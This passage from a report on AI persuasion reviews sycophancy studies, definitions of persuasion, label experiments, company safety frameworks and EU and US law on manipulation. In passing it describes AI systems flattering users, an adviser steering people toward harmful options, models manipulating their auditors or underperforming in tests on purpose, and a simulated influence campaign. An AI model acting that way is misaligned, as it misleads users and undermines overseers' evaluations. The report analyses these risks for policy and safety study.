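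The original model also tried to persuade doubtful users of 91 per cent of the harmless factual claims and 78 per cent of the controversial ones. Many users would want a model to argue for a fact they had wrongly doubted, so unprompted persuasion isn't always a fault. It is more worrying on controversial subjects, although the judge may have counted some replies as persuasion when they only explained the other side.

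### Agreement that makes people surer

The simulated users in that study all doubted the claims, so the test could not detect a model that persuades people by agreeing with them. Reinforcing a view also counts as persuasion under the definition used here. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy, but they measure it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some of the behaviors they measure, including agreeing with false statements, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts and supporting their existing political views.

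Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Sycophantic replies led people to rate themselves about 1.1 points higher on having been right and about 0.5 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship. The first effect was stronger among people with a more favourable attitude to AI. People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep it agreeable.

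Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They tested the common fear that sycophantic advice pushes people towards more extreme versions of the decisions they already favour. They gave 1,500 participants AI advice across 30 decision settings. The advice was sycophantic, but it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn something from the advice and allow for its usual level of flattery, though they still respond to changes in that level.

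An invented example shows how allowing for flattery can help. Suppose 100 people each think there is a 60 per cent chance that they were right in a quarrel, and 60 of them were. A chatbot sides with 95 per cent of those who were right and 80 per cent of those who were wrong. It will then side with 57 people who were right and 32 who were wrong, so someone it agrees with should become only slightly more confident:

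57 ÷ (57 + 32) ≈ 64%

The chatbot's rare disagreement is much more informative than its agreement. It disagrees with three people who were right and eight who were wrong, so someone it disagrees with should lower her confidence that she is right from 60 per cent to about 27 per cent. The danger is greatest for a user who assumes the chatbot agrees only with people who are right.

The findings of the two experiments can both be true. AI advice might bring people closer together than no advice would, while making them surer of themselves than franker AI advice would. The subject of the advice may also matter. An AI adviser may have facts relevant to a financial choice, but in a quarrel it usually gets only one side of the story, so it has less to offer besides agreement.

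### Purpose, function or effect

If persuasion requires a purpose, most of the experiments in which an AI system favored one side count as persuasion, because researchers supplied the opinions. An agent that favored the same side by accident would not count, even if an analyst had the same conversation with it. This rule excludes weather forecasts, but whether a message counts then depends on what a company intended, which outsiders often cannot find out and the company can easily deny.

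Defining persuasion by its effect avoids that problem. Researchers can randomly assign people assistants with opposite leans and compare what they decide, without having to establish what anyone intended. But under this definition, useful information would count as persuasion whenever it changed someone's mind, while a failed attempt to promote a conspiracy theory would not. Measuring an effect also requires a comparison. Anthropic's researchers could compare two opposite leans, but to measure the effect of an agent's ordinary defaults, they would first have to decide what a neutral agent would do, and a neutral agent may not exist.

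Under a functional definition, a message would count as persuasion if its tendency to influence people helps explain why the system produces it. This extends one of the tests for manipulation without intent. An instruction to persuade would meet the definition, as would training that rewarded convincing replies. This seems the best way to understand "designed" when applied to AI, because it excludes most weather forecasts and includes failed attempts to persuade.

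Its main drawback is that applying it requires evidence about how a company trained and tested its model, which outsiders seldom have. Some cases would also remain unclear. If users reward flattering replies because they enjoy them, the flattery's function is to please users, and making them more certain may be only a side effect. Making them more certain would become part of the function if the company found that more certain users came back more often and selected replies for that reason.

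A purely accidental lean would still fall outside this definition. An agent might favour yield per hectare only because most of the studies in its training data did, and a cooperative might keep or close its advisory service as a result. Safety tests therefore need to measure the effects of such a lean, even if researchers do not call it persuasion.

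## Whether labels, company rules and law can limit AI persuasion

AI persuasion is hard to regulate because outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone meant a system to persuade. Lawmakers have nevertheless written rules that require companies to label AI-written messages, and the European Union has banned some manipulative systems. AI companies have also set rules for their own models. These safeguards all rest on assumptions about how persuasion works. For example, a label weakens a message only if readers give less weight to messages they know are AI-written. Similarly, a company can hold back a dangerously persuasive model only if it can identify one through testing.

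### Labels on AI-written messages

The EU's AI Act requires some AI-generated content to carry a label. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have imposed similar duties, but neither passed. Supporters of labels hope that readers will think more critically about a message if they know a machine wrote it.

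Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or importing cheaper drugs. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

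Of those given the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it. Without a label, only 31 per cent thought AI had written the message, so the label gave most readers new information. But it had no detectable effect on how much they changed their minds. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have reduced the effect by up to about 18 per cent without being detected, but probably not by much more. The label also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

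This result makes sense if evidence is mostly what persuades people, because a fact about drug prices is equally relevant whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues had told GPT-4o to use evidence and cite experts, and they expect that a label might matter more for messages that sound personal. For example, a hospice letter about the writer's dying mother loses most of its force if a label shows that the writer is an AI, which has no mother.

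The researchers also chose policies on which few people have firm views, and described the AI as an expert, which is more flattering than most labels would be. Older participants responded about three points less to the AI label than to the human one.

Other experiments have found that labels matter more. Rogiers and colleagues describe two of them. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. In the other, people liked GPT-3's vaccine messages less if they knew the source. People can dislike a message's author and still accept its argument, so these results are compatible with the finding by Gallegos and colleagues. In a third study, people thought an adviser less competent once they learned it was an AI, but rated its advice just as highly and were equally willing to use it.

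The Debrief reports that disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. If other studies find the same, a general labelling rule could do harm, because a health service that labelled accurate leaflets written with AI help would lose some of its readers' trust. But credibility ratings do not show whether anyone's opinions changed, so this is weaker evidence about persuasion than a comparison of people's opinions before and after.

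### What labels can still do

A label can help people decide which messages to read and whom to hold responsible, even if it doesn't change how persuasive the messages are. If a campaign has to label its AI-written texts, journalists can count them and regulators can penalise the campaign for leaving labels off. Voters may also want to know whether they are arguing with a person or an AI.

A label identifying a persuader as an AI does not disclose its purpose. A notice that Sabour and colleagues' adviser was an AI would not have told people that it earned points for steering them to a harmful option. Information about a persuader's loyalties may be more useful, since a warning of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. A notice such as "this assistant earns a commission on the products it recommends" might therefore weaken persuasion more than "written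 by AI". This would need testing, because telling people that an AI would try to change their minds made little difference in the debunking experiments.

The EU's rule also has a large gap. It covers written text only when it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign could therefore send out AI-written leaflets unlabelled if a volunteer checked each one and the campaign took editorial responsibility for them.

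### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and brought part of it back

AI companies can act earlier than readers by testing a model before they release it. Several publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find them.

In its first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that posed more than a medium risk. OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, tracks three areas and no longer includes persuasion.

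The new version of OpenAI's risk framework tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating misuse, and using its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

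Later evidence supports this decision in one respect, since the effect of a single conversation with AI mostly faded within months in the 2026 contest and so does not seem irreversible. But an election result stands even if voters later return to their earlier views. Persuasion is also easier to measure than many other dangers, because researchers can test it directly on volunteers, which they cannot do with a biological weapon.

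Fortune reported that safety experts were divided over the revision as a whole, and that some welcomed its clearer categories. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks the company would research. That list included risks that also did not yet meet the five criteria, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests.

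A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to explain how the company meets its legal obligations. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with examples including election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It sets out three tiers of danger for cyberattacks and for weapons, with examples of what a model could do at each tier, but no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

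AI companies have good reason to monitor use across accounts. One persuasive letter about a railway looks the same whether a resident or a foreign intelligence agency asked for it, but a thousand similar letters from linked accounts look like a coordinated campaign. However, monitoring finds misuse only after it has begun, and a company cannot monitor people who run an open model on their own computers. Monitoring also does nothing about a slant the company itself has given its model.

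### Google DeepMind's threshold

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google had added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, making severe harm more likely than it would be without generative AI.

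The company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches the threshold. Axios was told that these include studies with human participants, and Google DeepMind (2026) linked the experiments on Gemini by Akbulut and colleagues to the same threshold. If a model reaches it, staff must add safeguards, such as training it to refuse or suspending abusive accounts, and test how easily people can bypass them. They then write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body must approve the safety case before release.

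Google DeepMind also recommends protecting such a model against theft, but at a lower security level than it recommends for a model that could automate AI research. It reasons that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

The framework's weak point is its definition of the threshold. The Gemini experiments produced odds ratios for changing a belief or signing a petition, but the framework does not specify how large an odds ratio must be to count as "substantially", or how signing a petition relates to severe harm. The tests also cannot distinguish manipulation from fair argument. Google DeepMind describes the threshold as exploratory and expects to revise it.

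The framework also lets the company take its rivals into account. If other public models are equally capable and less well protected, releasing one more adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for each company, but if they all follow it, highly manipulative models could become normal without anyone having decided that they were safe.

### Anthropic's two documents

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for persuasion. It mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do, for instance to the people who assess its safety. The policy therefore addresses the risk that AI could persuade its own auditors, but not the risk that a campaign could use an obedient model to mislead voters.

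Anthropic deals with such campaigns in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. When it announced the framework in December 2025, its summary of the risks left out harmful manipulation. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) included manipulation in its description and said the framework had tiers for assessing each risk.

One test result shows how hard such tiers are to use. Anthropic tested whether a version of its model Mythos 5.1 trained to help with any request could run an influence campaign by itself. It scored in the range the company associates with its second tier for manipulation. But the test was a simulation and appeared to be saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top to be distinguished. A high score shows that a model can organise a campaign but doesn't show whether real people would believe it.

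| Company | Document | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation | How the company looks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No longer tracked | Usage rules and investigations of misuse |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Listed as a systemic risk, without tiers | Mainly monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Exploratory threshold | Tests before release, including studies with people |
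| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | No threshold | Not covered, except in misaligned models |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, as described in July 2026 | Covered, with tiers | Tests including a simulated influence campaign |

Legal pressure probably explains why OpenAI and Anthropic cover manipulation in their compliance documents but set no threshold for it in their voluntary ones. The EU's code of practice helps developers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act. METR, a research organisation, based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on that code. Under the template, developers always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and define at least one tier beyond what their models can already do. OpenAI's section on manipulation is incomplete by that standard.

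### Rules on political campaigning

OpenAI can enforce its restriction on campaigning without measuring how persuasive a model is. Its staff only have to recognise a campaign, which is easy if the customer is a candidate's office but harder if a consultant asks for help with "community outreach".

In the 2026 midterms, suppliers openly sold chatbots to American campaigns for texting voters. Outsiders cannot tell whether a supplier is breaking a model's rules unless it says which model it uses. A supplier that loses access to one model can switch to another whose maker allows campaigning, or run an open one. Using an open model might not make its chatbot much less persuasive, since the small Llama model matched GPT-4o's persuasiveness after researchers added a reward model.

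Companies test how their models respond to political requests. Anthropic introduced longer test conversations on election integrity for Claude Opus 5, and the model gave fewer failed or borderline answers than Opus 4.8. This shows that the newer model did better in tests, but not how many campaigns got what they wanted from it.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

A company can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes, as OpenAI did, but it cannot rewrite a law. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in certain harmful ways. The European Commission's guidelines divide the ban into conditions, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that a system violates the ban only if it meets all of them. The main conditions concern the technique the system uses, the person's decision and the harm involved.

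The EU ban applies to an AI system only if three conditions are met. The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The technique must distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

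The ban covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, although the word "purposefully" seems to require an intention. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. It could therefore cover a chatbot that learned manipulative tactics in training.

A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system distorts people's behaviour and significant harm is likely, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. National market surveillance authorities enforce both bans and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI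 Practices* reports.

### A chatbot that sells with true claims

The supplement chatbot in the earlier example frightens a 62-year-old woman with accurate figures and leaves out how little the tablets would help. It does not use a subliminal technique, because she can read every word. A regulator could argue that the selection of facts is deceptive or purposefully manipulative, especially if the shop had tested several versions and kept the most frightening, but the shop would answer that everything it told her was true.

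The regulator would next have to show that the technique changed her decision. If the chatbot sells to 40 in 100 customers and an honest version sells to 35, nobody can tell which five of the 40 buyers would have refused the honest version. The Act also covers the behaviour of "a group of persons", so a comparison of this kind might be enough, but the regulator would have to get the data from the shop.

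The case would probably fail because the ban requires significant harm. If the tablets are safe and cost little, the woman has lost only a few euros. The result would be different if she stopped taking a prescribed bone medicine because she trusted the tablets, or if the chatbot sold her a subscription she could not afford. The second ban might apply because of her age, but it also requires significant harm. Article 5 therefore does not cover process harm alone. Ordinary EU consumer law is more likely to help, because it forbids traders from leaving out important information that a buyer needs and does not require significant harm.

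If the chatbot instead told her how little the tablets would do, and then gave her a dozen true and relevant facts about bones, it would probably not even meet the first condition. Yet the experiments suggest that long, factual answers persuade people best. Article 5 is a law against manipulation, so it does not restrict most of AI's persuasive power.

Political persuasion is even harder to fit into the law. A chatbot that misleads someone into voting for a different candidate has clearly changed a decision, but it is not obvious what significant harm the voter has suffered.

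### American state laws

Several American states have passed narrower rules. California's 2018 law on bots makes it illegal to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under this law. New York requires companion chatbots to tell users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues, that the chatbot is not human. A 2025 California law requires a similar notice whenever a reasonable person might think a companion chatbot was human.

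These laws are based on the assumption that the main danger is that people will mistake a machine for a person. They would have applied to the false identities in the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment only if the accounts had been selling something, influencing a vote or acting as companions. The supplement chatbot could comply by saying it is an AI, and a companion chatbot that reminds its user it is not human can still make her feel guilty for saying goodnight.

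A 2025 Texas law forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent of getting people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. This rule is easier to apply than a general ban on manipulation because it lists specific outcomes. But because it requires intent, it may not cover a model that learned to encourage these acts in training without its developer intending it.

### Speech, health and vague standards

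Rules against persuasion could suppress legitimate speech. Political argument is meant to change minds, and American courts protect it strongly. A law that capped how persuasive a chatbot could be would penalise good arguments and deprive listeners of some they might want to hear. A duty to disclose who is paying for a chatbot, or what it has been told to achieve, is easier to defend because it leaves every argument available. Disclosure would still burden some speakers, such as a small campaign group that fears reprisals if it names its donors.

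A second worry is that such rules would stop useful persuasion. A chatbot that helps smokers quit may need to mention frightening facts, and one that debunks a vaccine rumour has to change someone's mind. Article 5 mostly avoids this problem by requiring significant harm, and the Act's preamble says that the bans should not affect lawful medical practice, such as psychological treatment. But companies may still train their models to avoid any appeal to fear rather than risk large fines, and a smoker who asks for a blunt account of lung cancer could then get a vague one. Labels may also weaken useful persuasion if people trust a vaccine message less because AI wrote it.

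The standards are also vague. Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is, and no numerical threshold defines "significant" harm or a "substantial" change of belief. According to eucrim, the Commission recommends judging each case in its context. Courts already do this with words such as "misleading" and "reasonable", whose meaning becomes clearer as decisions accumulate. Until that happens with these standards, cautious developers may make their systems refuse too much, while less careful ones risk breaking the rules.

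Specific rules would be clearer. A regulator could forbid chatbots to invent a shortage or hide a commission, and could check for both by reading transcripts and contracts. But a company can obey a list of forbidden tactics and find others, such as the charm used by the AI adviser in Sabour and colleagues' study. Requiring accurate arguments has a similar weakness, because a model can mislead with true statements. Regulators could also test outcomes by having some volunteers shop with a company's chatbot and others with a neutral adviser, then comparing how often each group ended up with a product that was bad for them.
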